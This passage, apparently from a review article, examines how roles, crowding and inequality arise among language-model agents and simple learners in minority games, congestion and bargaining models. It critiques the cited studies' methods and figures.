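The chance is already 58% for four agents and 61% for ten. As *N* grows, the term after the minus sign approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so the chance approaches 63%. It levels off there instead of rising to 100% because adding agents also adds lanes, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

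By the same calculation, about 37% of a large team's lanes have one agent, 37% go unused, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Most of the agents are in these shared lanes, where they collide.

If an agent earns 1 for having a lane to itself and loses 1 for a collision, the average reward is 0.37 − 0.63, or about −0.26, without roles and 1 with assigned lanes. The loss of about 1.26 per agent is close to its maximum even in fairly small teams, and it does not shrink in large ones. These figures assume that the agents spread their choices evenly. Language-model copies that all favour the same lane would collide more often.

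### When fixed roles go out of date

Numbering the agents and giving each a permanent lane would end the collisions. Lee and colleagues accept this solution for a situation that never changes, but they object that the best assignment may depend on something no agent can observe, such as a bottleneck elsewhere in a warehouse. The agents then keep to roles that used to work, and further training doesn't help because they never receive that information.

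In one example, four agents work for 200 steps, and the correct assignment of agents to lanes changes every 25 steps. A coordinator can see the change and sends out new assignments at regular intervals. If it sends them every 25 steps, the team always has the right roles, but if it sends them only every 50 steps, it skips every second change and the agents spend half their time in the wrong lanes. Between messages, the agents keep following their latest assignment, so they can still act if the coordinator fails.

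The argument depends on the change being hidden. In DivvyBench the labels never change either, but both agents can see the scene and use it to work out a new division at every step. The label "leader" only settles who goes first, so it doesn't go out of date when someone takes a ball, as a label for a fixed job could.

This flexibility weakens when the agents' views differ. When the target list was reversed for one agent, teams using Yuan and colleagues' full instructions still succeeded in 99% of competitive episodes, but their success in the mixed version fell from 99% to 83%, even though both agents still had all the information they needed. Agents that each see only part of a changing situation would probably find it harder to agree on new roles, and a coordinator would be most useful there.

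### Taking away the agents' numbers

Giving each agent its own number can also matter while agents are learning. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests this with small neural networks instead of language models. Its agents cross a square grid to reach a single goal, and the team succeeds if everyone arrives. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.005 per step. All the agents share one network, but each includes its own number in the input.

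With the numbers, teams coordinated reliably on small, sparsely filled grids and jammed on large or crowded ones. On grids between these extremes, they repeatedly learned to coordinate and then lost the ability. Without the numbers, the success rate hardly changed with crowding, and neither reliable coordination nor the cycle of learning and losing it appeared. The agents' errors in predicting future reward also varied less from step to step. The study attributes both the coordination and its collapse to asymmetries that build up as the agents adapt to one another.

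The conclusion follows partly from the definitions. In this part of the study, "drift" means how far one agent's conditions differ from the average for all agents. This difference is automatically close to zero when all the agents follow the same policy. The evidence on learning is also inconsistent, because the main text describes the size of the network's updates as steady without the numbers, while the appendix describes the updates as several times larger and much noisier. The comparison covered only the two smaller grid sizes.

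The experiment suggests that numbering agents that share a network can help them coordinate, as Tessera and colleagues found in their simpler game. But it measured the team's success and how stable its learning was, not which agents took which roles or how much each earned, so it provides no evidence that numbering the agents made their rewards unequal.

### Roles that nobody assigned

Other language-model agents have divided up work without assigned roles. SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT introduced in August 2026, puts hundreds of initially identical agents in a shared space with materials to build from. According to Envisioning's technology glossary (2026), the agents design structures and write programs to control them. A simulator then removes the agents and tests whether what they built still works under disturbances the agents have not seen.

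Some agents became explorers, while others built things, maintained them or coordinated the other agents. On his website, Stephen Downes quotes a statement, apparently from the same paper, that no agent "was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker". Envisioning's *Emergent role differentiation* explains that such roles don't need a specification for each role or a central controller.

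The shared world acted as a memory, because agents could find and continue what others had left. Agents can therefore divide labour without an agreement, since one that comes across a half-finished or damaged structure has a reason to finish or repair it. The researchers compared these societies with agents that worked alone. Downes quotes their finding that interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a whole collection of technology, and less when the aim was to find a single record-breaking object.

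The agents started out identical but probably soon diverged, because agents in different places in a spatial world encounter different materials and neighbours and so build up different histories. A reversed list was enough to separate two agents in DivvyBench, so position and history are the most likely causes of the split here. To test this, researchers could restart the same world with two agents' places swapped and see whether their roles swapped too.

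The roles in SwarmWorld look like a division of labour, but there is no sign so far that they made some agents richer than others. After the agents are gone, the simulator scores what their society has built, so the score does not naturally belong to any individual. An explorer and a caretaker may do very different amounts of work, but that does not mean their rewards differ.

### Specialists created by competition

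In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, the learners compete directly, and their roles begin to diverge by chance. The learners are eight simple statistical programs that make forecasts on real data, such as weather records or cryptocurrency prices, over 500 rounds. In each round, all the learners face the same condition, such as rainy or clear weather. Each learner chooses one of five forecasting methods, and the learner with the best result wins the round.

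All eight start with the same beliefs about which methods work in which conditions. They choose by drawing at random from those beliefs, so they can pick different methods even in the first round. Only the winner updates its beliefs. A learner that happens to win on a rainy day therefore becomes more likely to repeat a method that works in rain. This gives it a better chance of winning the next time it rains, much as regular visitors to the El Farol bar build on their early luck.

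The study measures how strongly each learner concentrates on one condition. If *a*ᵢ is the learner's preference for condition *i*, and there are *R* conditions, the index is:

specialisation = 1 + (sum of *a*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ) / log *R*

An even spread gives 0 and an exclusive preference for one condition gives 1. The average across six datasets was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. With four conditions, 0.33 corresponds to a preference of about 70% for one condition and 10% for each of the others. When the experimenter added a bonus of up to 30% for learners in their favourite condition, the average rose to 0.75, or a preference of about 92% for one condition.

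Most of the final figure therefore came from the bonus. The index is also a poor measure of whether the learners divided the conditions between them, because eight learners that all specialised in rain would each score 1. Without the bonus, a learner's recorded preference doesn't affect its choices and is only a running record of its wins. If one condition is much more common than the others, every learner's record will lean towards it.

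The learners' methods are better evidence of a division of labour. On average, 87% of the available methods were the regular choice of at least one learner. These populations also performed 26.5% better than populations in which every learner always used the single best method. But one learner that changed its method with the weather might have done just as well, and the study acknowledges that it did not test this.

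The study also compared its learners with three standard methods for training groups of agents. Those methods had an average index of only 0.17, but the figures for two of them are identical to three decimal places on all four datasets tested, so the comparison needs checking.

Unlike the leader and follower in DivvyBench, these specialists could easily end up with unequal rewards. If four conditions are equally common and each has two equally good specialists, every learner wins one round in eight. But if one condition has a single specialist and another has three, the single specialist wins a quarter of all rounds, while each of the three wins a twelfth. The study doesn't report how many rounds each learner won, so the size of any such gap is unknown. A learner in a crowded niche could move to an emptier one, but under these rules it would first have to beat a more practiced specialist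 there.

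## Language-model agents competing for limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested groups of three or four language-model agents in a small version of the El Farol bar. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource, such as electricity or computing time. The system can supply one or two units, depending on the run. If the agents request more than that, the system overloads and nobody gets any, unlike in the forecasting contest, where every round had one winner whatever the learners chose.

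The payoff rule treats requesting and staying away as mirror images:

- **Requesting** earns +1 if demand is within capacity and −1 if the system overloads.
- **Staying away** earns +1 if the system overloads and −1 if it doesn't.

The agents know the capacity, the number of players and the demand in recent rounds, but they can't communicate. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agent instances in all.

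Their benchmark is a group of agents that request at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand then equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each requests a third of the time:

- no requests: (2/3)³ = 8/27
- exactly one request: 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27
- two or three requests: 7/27, or 25.9%

The system therefore overloads in 25.9% of rounds. With four agents and two units, it overloads in 31.25% of rounds. But in that setting, groups of smaller language models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

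### Overload and the agents' own goal

The benchmark suits an operator who wants to avoid overload, but the prompt asked the agents to maximise their own payoffs. With three agents and one unit of capacity, the payoff rule is the same as in a three-player minority game. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent requests the unit half the time, and the system overloads in 50% of rounds.

With four agents and two units, a request succeeds if at most one of the other three agents also makes one. Staying away pays only if all three others request. If everyone requests with probability *p*, the two options are equally good when:

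(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³

This gives a *p* of about 0.65 and an overload rate of about 57%. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to the rate independent agents would produce if they pursued the goal in the prompt. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the best strategy for an agent's score can differ from the safest one for the system.

The larger models overloaded the system more often than they would at this equilibrium. High demand is enough to explain this, since four agents that each independently requested 74% of the time would overload the system just as often. Mori and Johnson suggest instead that agents that reason alike make their requests at the same time. In separate runs where three agents shared a personality, the agents mostly requested too often, and the reported diversity scores imply a typical correlation of only about 0.1 between any two agents' choices.

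The comparison between model sizes is also weak. The runs differed in personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness, and the study gives no margins of error. Two of its figures conflict if they describe the same runs. The study reports that 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs of the large model belonged to a type that takes part in overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But overloading two units takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in overload in at least 54% of rounds.

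### Three types of agent

Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents into three types with k-means, which groups items with similar measurements. The table shows the averages for each type. The share of rounds in which agents got the resource comes from subtracting their requests during overload from their total requests.

| | Opportunistic | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of agents** | 48.1% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
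| **Rounds with a request** | 84.5% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| **Rounds with the resource** | about 11% | about 38% | about 2% |
| **Efficiency** | 0.131 | 0.624 | 0.101 |
| **Longest spell without the resource** | 35.0 rounds | 10.6 rounds | 73.5 rounds |

Efficiency appears to be the share of an agent's requests that succeed. The names are a little misleading, because Aggressive agents request the resource less often than Opportunistic agents but get it more than three times as often. Three Conservative agents did not get the resource in 100 rounds. Three Opportunistic agents never got it either, although they requested it in every round.

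### Did tribes emerge?

Mori and Johnson call the three types "tribes" and compare them to the factions in *Lord of the Flies*. But most of the agents did not start out alike. The experimenters gave each agent one of six personalities, five of which came with instructions. They told risk-averse agents, for example, to prefer staying at home when in doubt, and optimists to expect that the bar wouldn't be too crowded. These prompts assigned many of the roles before the first round. Of the risk-averse agents, 58% became Conservative, while 73% of the optimists and 74% of the trend-followers became Opportunistic.

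Neutral agents, which had no personality instructions, are a better test. Aggressive was the most common type among them, at 43%, and the other 57% were split between the other two types. This split could be a sign of symmetry breaking, but it could also come from differences between runs in the companions' personalities, the capacity and the underlying model. Mori and Johnson did not run any groups made up entirely of neutral agents.

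The randomness the experimenters added may also have shaped the types. In some runs, their software reversed each decision with a probability of 15%. An agent that always chose to request the resource would then actually request it in 85% of rounds. This is almost exactly the Opportunistic average, so many of these agents may have chosen to request it every time.

The types also don't correspond to groups that existed in the runs. The analysis pooled agents from all 43 runs, so most members of a "tribe" never met, and k-means always returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for. As Mori and Johnson note, the method may have put agents into the Conservative type partly because their runs were longer, since an agent in a 30-round run can't go 70 rounds without the resource. The data show that agents differed greatly in how often they requested and received the resource, but not that they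 formed factions or recognised one another as members of one.

### Seven small models with built-in groups

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses the same payoff rule with seven agents and capacities from one to six. The agents run on small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, chosen to represent software that could run on a car or a medical device.

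These models don't reason about the game. Each one sees a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4," and predicts the next number. The experiment's code then adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that are within capacity. If this total is *f* and the agent's disposition is *d*, then:

chance of requesting = *d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*)

Suppose a model forecasts a 20% chance that demand will be within capacity. A pure follower, with a disposition of 1, requests 20% of the time. An agent with a disposition of 0 acts against the forecast and requests 80% of the time. At 0.5, the forecast makes no difference. The design resembles the minority game in which agents follow or oppose a shared table, except that a model's forecast replaces the table.

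Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | identical | no | no |
| **2** | identical | yes | no |
| **3** | different | no | no |
| **4** | different | yes | no |
| **5** | different | yes | yes |

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the least overload. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost eliminated overload. Johnson concludes that sophistication helps when resources are abundant and hurts when they are scarce, and attributes the crossover to whether the groups fit within capacity.

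A simpler explanation is that the levels differ in how well demand tracks capacity. Level 1 agents request with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, as in Mori and Johnson's benchmark, without using a forecast, so their average demand always matches capacity. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If all the models made the same forecast, the followers and opposers would balance, and average demand would be 3.5 whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that demand in the grouped population did stay around three to four instead of rising with capacity.

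Coin tosses produce nearly the same pattern. Seven agents that each request half the time would overload a capacity of one in 94% of rounds and a capacity of six in less than 1%. Level 1 agents would overload these capacities in 26% and 34% of rounds, respectively. The coin-tossers start to do better than level 1 agents between capacities of three and four, where Johnson's crossover lies. The crossover therefore doesn't require sophisticated agents or tribes. These results also imply that the "cheap" devices Johnson recommends for scarce resources must have a request rate that suits the capacity.

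In larger populations of 15 agents, grouping itself cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. A group of seven usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner. Johnson argues that this split limits how many agents can change their choices together, which reduces variation in demand.

But separate code, rather than the language models, formed these groups. It tracked each agent's loyalty to its group and moved disloyal agents to the group that best matched their dispositions. The agents' starting dispositions also differed, although Johnson reports similar results when the code drew them at random. The split into followers and opposers is therefore weak evidence about whether identical language-model agents would form groups on their own.

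### Winning by holding back

At a capacity of one, followers at level 5 won 84.2% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson presents this as individuals benefiting from collective failure.

Most of those wins must have come from holding back during overload. A request succeeds only when the system isn't overloaded, which was the case in only 8.5% of rounds. Even if a follower had obtained the resource in every one of those rounds, the other 75.7 percentage points of its win rate would have come from holding back, so it got nothing in at least about 90% of its wins. The followers' average access must have been below 8.5%, because only one agent at a time could get the single unit.

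Followers hold back because their models predict that demand will exceed capacity. Opposers respond to the same kind of forecast by requesting the resource, which causes the overload that makes holding back the better choice. Followers therefore do poorly at getting the resource even though they predict demand well.

### Twenty agents that can talk

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used agents that were closer to identical. All twenty ran on GPT-4o, had no personality prompts and began with empty memories. They differed only in their names and starting positions on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when at least 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. The prompt gave them no goal and no payoffs. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, write a note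 for its own memory and send a message to others nearby.

Most agents headed for the bar anyway. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold, so the bar was usually a little too crowded. In the run that Takata and colleagues describe in most detail, some agents were still outside at the end. Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others.

An agent's history seems to have influenced its role. Agents that stayed after the bar first became crowded had usually been inside longer than those that soon left. This could be a form of early advantage, but it could also reflect where the agents were standing, since those deeper inside had further to walk to leave.

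Takata and colleagues also found that agents outside the bar stayed put in 81.2% of steps when it was crowded and 39.0% when it wasn't. They interpret this as the agents waiting for a better moment. But agents outside got no signal about crowding and couldn't exchange messages with those inside. The bar was emptiest early on, when most agents were still walking towards it, so timing may explain much of the difference.

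It is hard to say whether the agents outside the bar were worse off, because there was no score and some of them were chatting in groups. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. Their behaviour therefore depended partly on what the model had learned about bars.

### Tests with newer models

In several experiments from the second half of 2026, agents running on the same model get the same instructions and no assigned personalities. They mostly crowd together instead of settling into different roles.

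In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran a minority game with 11 agents, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An agent gains 1 for being on the smaller side and loses 1 otherwise. If every agent chose its side by coin toss, each would lose about 0.25 per round on average.

| Agents on the stronger model | Their average score | Average score of the others |
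|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | −0.26 |
| **1** | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| **2** | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| **3** | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| **6** | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| **11** | −0.40 | – |

One agent on the stronger model seemed to have an advantage, but when six of the 11 agents used that model, they did much worse than the five on the weaker one. The stronger model's choices were more predictable, so its six agents tended to choose the same side after the same history. When all six did so, they were in the majority and lost.

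Chong and colleagues derive the share of stronger agents at which the advantage should disappear. Suppose weaker agents choose the more popular side with probability ½ + *e*, and stronger agents choose the other side with probability *q*. The two groups' pulls cancel out when the share of stronger agents is:

2*e* / (2*e* + 2*q* − 1)

The estimates of 0.039 for *e* and 0.737 for *q* give a share of 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11. The measured scores are consistent with this, but each setting had only one to three runs, and the advantage of a single strong agent is within the margin of error. The loss with six is better supported because it appeared in both runs.

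*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a larger experiment with five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two servers. At the final decision, nine agents remained, and one server could handle six jobs and the other two. All nine agents saw the same record showing that the larger server was working again after a failure.

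With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose the larger server, so they completed about six of a possible eight jobs. Each agent there had a two-thirds chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the smaller server. Agents on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but favoured the smaller one and completed only 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server 74% of the time, the group would have averaged 7.40 jobs.

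A lottery decided which jobs an overcrowded server accepted, so agents that chose the same server had the same chance of having their jobs rejected. The outcome was wasteful, but no agent had a low-access role.

The agents took on different roles when each also received its own random number, with no instructions for using it. GPT-6.1 Sol agents never chose the smaller server when their number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. In a later comparison, groups in which each agent had a different number completed 7.25 jobs on average, against 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number. A small difference in input was also enough to produce different roles in DivvyBench.

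In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), thirteen models faced copies of themselves without communicating. Two leading models did better than the Nash equilibrium in pairs, but performance dropped sharply in teams of four or more.

Repeated experience doesn't necessarily lead the agents to spread out either. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the same road, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents were told each day which road was less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many drivers might switch to it, about 96% of them stayed on the crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

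With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Few agents switched, even after 100 rounds. In groups of 20, an agent that reached the emptier road typically went back the next day. Simple reinforcement learners would tend to repeat a choice that worked, which is how regulars emerge in the El Farol bar problem. These agents seem to have given the forecast more weight than their own experience.

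The result depends on the model and its settings. When the same model reasoned before answering, it didn't get stuck on one road, but the warning still made trips longer. GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning got stuck even without the warning.

### What a low-access role means for the user

An agent can score well while obtaining little or nothing for the person or device it serves. Under Mori and Johnson's payoff rule, an agent that never requests the resource gains a point in every overloaded round and loses one in every other round, so its score depends on how often the system overloads. If the system overloads 72.5% of the time, that agent averages +0.45 per round while its user gets nothing. If the others then learn to stay within capacity, its score falls towards −1, although its user is no worse off.

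Other payoff schemes reflect access more closely. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), for example, an agent earns 10 for visiting an uncrowded bar and 1 for staying home.

The harm from losing access depends on what the user needs. A job that can run at any time loses little by waiting, but a medical device may need to send an alert immediately. Johnson gives the example of hospital monitors, pumps and ventilators that share a wireless channel. A monitor that held back whenever it expected congestion could win most rounds and still fail to send an urgent alert. For such a device, the longest wait matters more than how many requests succeed. A device that gets through once every ten rounds has the same total as one that gets through ten times in a row and then waits 90 rounds, but only the first can report a problem promptly.

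An operator may also overlook an agent that has stopped requesting capacity. Mori and Johnson call this a "silent failure mode", because a device that makes no requests doesn't trigger an overload alarm. Opportunistic agents also get little, but their failed requests are visible.

Users could put their own agents in this position without realising it. Someone might ask for a cautious assistant to avoid risky purchases, without meaning it to give up its place in every queue. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, count an agent's disposition among the qualities that can give one user an advantage over another, and note that the best disposition depends on the setting. Speed of learning can matter too. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), agents that learned at the same rate had no lasting gap in travel times, but slower learners had persistently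 longer trips than faster ones. Overall efficiency seemed unaffected, so a system-wide average would not have shown the difference.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many people's assistants sharing an online service that slows down under heavy use. The assistants act too quickly for their users to approve every request, so users can only set a general policy. A user whose restrained assistant gets poor results might copy someone with a more selfish one. When Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of imitation in three other games where individual and group interests conflict, selfish strategies took over in larger groups and left the group as a whole with low rewards.

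The road experiment shows how much time users could lose by delegating to the same model as everyone else. Ezaki and colleagues put people and agents on the same two roads, in groups of 20 that received the tip and the warning. With five agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. With ten of each, the agents took 66.5 minutes and the people 57.2. With 15 agents and five people, the agents took 80.2 minutes and the people 43.5, because the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. No one depended on these agents for a ride, but if people had, their trips would have taken longer as more of them did so.

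## Arbitrary labels in bargaining and hiring

A label can divide a population whose members are otherwise alike. If agents can see the label and remember how others with it have acted, they can use it to decide who takes which role, much as two copies of a language model did with "leader" and "follower". When the roles have unequal rewards, everyone with the same label can end up with the lower reward.

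### Bargaining with two meaningless tags

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates agents that meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If the two demands add up to 100% or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

| | Second demands high | Second demands medium | Second demands low |
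|---|---|---|---|
| **First demands high** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **First demands medium** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **First demands low** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

There are three pure equilibria: both agents demand medium, or one demands high and the other low, either way round.

Each agent remembers what its most recent partners demanded and expects the next one to behave like them. It usually makes the demand that would get it the largest share on average, but sometimes chooses at random. When all the agents look alike, they settle into either medium demands or a "fractious" state, where some demand high, others demand low, and the average share is only about a quarter of the pie. Agents keep switching between high and low demands, so no lasting classes form. Gros's agents, by contrast, form classes without any labels.

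Axtell and colleagues then gave 50 agents a dark tag and 50 a light one. The tags don't affect payoffs, but agents remember them, and an agent that meets a dark partner considers only its past dark partners. Suppose that, by chance, 9 of a light agent's last 20 dark partners demanded high, 8 medium and 3 low. Its expected payoffs against the next one are:

- demanding high: 70 × 3/20 = 10.5
- demanding medium: 50 × 11/20 = 27.5
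- demanding low: 30

The light agent therefore demands low. If other light agents do the same, a dark agent may remember 15 low demands and 5 medium ones from its last 20 light partners. It then expects 52.5 from demanding high and 50 from demanding medium, so it demands high. Light agents then remember more high demands, which makes them even more likely to demand low.

In one run, the population reached this state after 225 periods, with each agent bargaining about once per period. Agents with the same tag split the pie equally, but dark agents took 70 from light agents and left them 30. Since about half of an agent's partners share its tag, dark agents would average about 60 overall and light agents about 40 if nobody made random demands. In a run from another random start, the two groups ended up treating each other equally. In a third, the light agents gave in to the dark ones and also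 fought among themselves. Axtell and colleagues show one run of each kind and don't report how often each occurs.

The unequal state is hard to leave. A light agent with a memory of 20 would prefer a medium demand only if fewer than 8 of its last 20 dark partners had demanded high, but normally about 17 do. Dark agents change more easily. If one remembers 6 medium demands and 14 low ones, it expects 49 from demanding high and 50 from demanding medium. But light agents meet 50 different dark agents, so one dark agent switching to medium would barely change what they remember.

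No one knows how long the classes last on average. Axtell and colleagues tried a population with ten agents per group, a memory of ten and 10% random demands, but it reached equality too rarely for them to measure the average. The long waiting times they report are for the fractious state without tags, where ten agents with a memory of 13 took over 100,000 periods to reach equal sharing. In the very long run, equal sharing is the most likely state if random demands are rare and both the memory and the population are large enough. But that may not help agents that bargain only a few thousand times.

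*New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza, 2011) reports a detailed replication of the model, and *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) places the model's agents on a lattice, where areas with different norms can coexist.

### What if agents could change their label?

A light agent that could become dark would get 50 instead of 30 with dark agents and 70 instead of 50 with light ones, so the inequality depends on the tags being fixed.

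Herold and Kuzmics (2016), in *The evolution of taking roles*, analyse games where agents choose their own labels and labels that earn more become more common. In these games, as in the 10/6 game, the best reply to either option is the other one. When behaviour is stable, two agents with different labels always take opposite roles, while two with the same label mix as in the symmetric equilibrium. If there are only two labels, one is always on top. For the 10/6 game, the average rewards are:

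| | Partner has top label | Partner has bottom label |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has top label** | 5 | 10 |
| **Agent has bottom label** | 6 | 5 |

Agents move to the top label until five in six have it, which removes its advantage. Agents with either label then earn 5.83, more than the 5 they expect without labels but less than the 8 they would average if every pair took opposite roles.

The bottom label stays in use here because an agent on B does better if its partner is on A (6) than if its partner is also on B (0). In Chicken Coop, the game with the dominance hierarchies, an agent that yields does better if its partner yields too. An agent there would earn more with the top label than with the bottom one, whether its partner had the top label (−0.77 versus −2) or the bottom label (5 versus −0.77). Every agent would switch to the top label, and labels would no longer help the agents take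 different roles.

Three labels can do better by forming a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each label dominates one of the others and yields to the third. All three then earn the same. By Herold and Kuzmics's formula, agents in the 10/6 game would average 7, and those in Chicken Coop about 0.74. The circle is stable if two agents that both yield get less than the average of the two unequal payoffs, as they do in both games. With any number of labels, the ones that remain in a stable population earn the same on average, so lasting inequality between groups requires something that stops agents from changing their label.

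### Equal candidates, unequal pay

Job candidates often can't change which group employers see them as part of. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, Kamp and Fish (2025) model a hiring market where all candidates are equally skilled and all firms are alike. A firm and a candidate meet and bargain over a surplus of 1, to which both have an equal claim. A coin toss decides who proposes a split first. If the other side rejects it, either can return to the market. If both stay, they swap roles, and the surplus shrinks by a factor δ (delta).

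Candidates come in two types that differ only in their bargaining strategies. A firm can bargain differently with each type only if it can tell them apart, and a visible label would be enough for that.

Kamp and Fish proved that a wide range of splits can be equilibria, including very unequal ones. Their conditions become simpler when rearranged. In every match, each side must get at least:

(1 − δ)/2 + τ × (what it expects from its next match)

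Here τ (tau) must be no larger than δ²/(1 + δ). Kamp and Fish describe τ as the cost of returning to the market, but in their formulas it is the fraction of the next payoff that an agent keeps. An agent therefore loses more by walking away when τ is low.

Suppose δ is 0.9, τ is 0.4 and the two types are equally common. Favoured candidates can then get 71% of the surplus while the others get 8%. A disfavoured candidate accepts 8% because every other firm would offer the same, so walking away is worth only 0.4 × 0.083, or about 0.03. An equal split also meets the conditions, so the inequality depends only on what everyone expects. Agents enforce the expected split by threatening to bargain more harshly if the other side departs from it. These threats are credible because carrying them out is in the agent's own interest.

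The gap between the two types can be as large as (δ − τ)/(1 − τ*p*), where *p* is the share of favoured candidates. This maximum is 0.625 in this example, and would still be 0.5 if hardly any candidates were favoured. With the same δ and τ, firms could also keep 92% of the surplus from every candidate.

Kamp and Fish also studied whether agents could learn such outcomes, using a simpler game with one firm, one candidate and two rounds of offers. Both sides use a standard algorithm that favours strategies that would have done well against the opponent's past play. Suppose the firm plays separate games with two candidates and starts by offering each of them half the pie. If the pie is divided into sixteenths, one candidate can end up with 1/16 and the other with 15/16 just because they started with different strategies. This shows how individuals can diverge, but not why members of the same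 group would end up alike. For that, they would have to start with similar strategies or learn from one another.

Kamp and Fish do not test a remedy. They warn that equalising resources may not produce lasting equality, because the candidates were already equal in merit and entitlement when the gap appeared. But their formula implies that the largest possible gap shrinks when candidates and firms lose less by walking away.

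### Copying successful members of one's own group

Group inequality can also arise when people treat all partners alike but learn mainly from their own group. *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification* (Henrich and Boyd, 2008) models people who copy whoever earns more. Each person has one of two specialities, H or L. Trade produces a surplus *G* only between people with different specialities. The person with H gets a share *s* of at least half, and the person with L gets the rest.

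Suppose there are two groups, and people always trade with someone from the other group. If most of the first group specialises in H, then L is the more successful speciality in the second. People in the second group who copy their successful neighbours will therefore keep choosing L, even though the first group earns more.

Mixing between the groups weakens this process. If *m* is the rate at which people or ideas move between groups, and *b* is how strongly people respond to differences in earnings, the groups stay stratified when:

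*b* × *G* × *s*(1 − *s*) > 2*m*

Without stratification, both groups end up with the same share of H specialists, equal to *s*. A larger surplus makes stratification easier to maintain. With *b* at 0.01, *G* at 50 and *s* at 0.7, it lasts as long as the mixing rate is below 5.25%. If *s* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 2.25%. The more unequal split makes stratification less stable because L specialists get only 5 per trade instead of 15, so they lose less if they try H. When Henrich and Boyd added migration towards the richer group to the model, stratification became possible under a wider range of conditions.

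The lower group sometimes benefits from stratification. With *s* at 0.7, everyone gains an average of only 10.5 from trade in the equal outcome, because people often meet someone with the same speciality. The equations imply that in a stratified society with 1% mixing, the lower group gains about 13.6 and the upper group about 31.6. With 5% mixing, the lower group gains only about 9.3, so mixing that is too weak to end stratification can leave that group worse off than either equality or nearly complete separation.

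Stratified societies produce more in total, up to *G* per trade against at most *G*/2 for equal ones. Henrich and Boyd suggest this could help them outcompete equal societies. But specialists who split the gains from each trade evenly would produce just as much, and Henrich and Boyd expect competition between societies to favour such splits in the long run.

In this model, stratification lasts only if the groups trade mostly with each other. If people choose partners without regard to group, members of both groups meet the same mix of partners, so stratification can't last. Stratification among the agents with tags doesn't require this, because they can treat dark and light partners differently even when they meet them at random.

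### Favouring one's own group

Language-model agents may respond to a group's label before they have any experience of that group. *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents saw in later turns. For example, a compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral reply left it unchanged.

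Lee tested six model families with 7 to 12 billion parameters under three conditions, running each combination 20 times. The table shows how much more agents trusted their own group than the other group at the end.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Visible, with limited cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| **Falcon** | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| **Mistral** | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
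| **Llama** | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| **Gemma** | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
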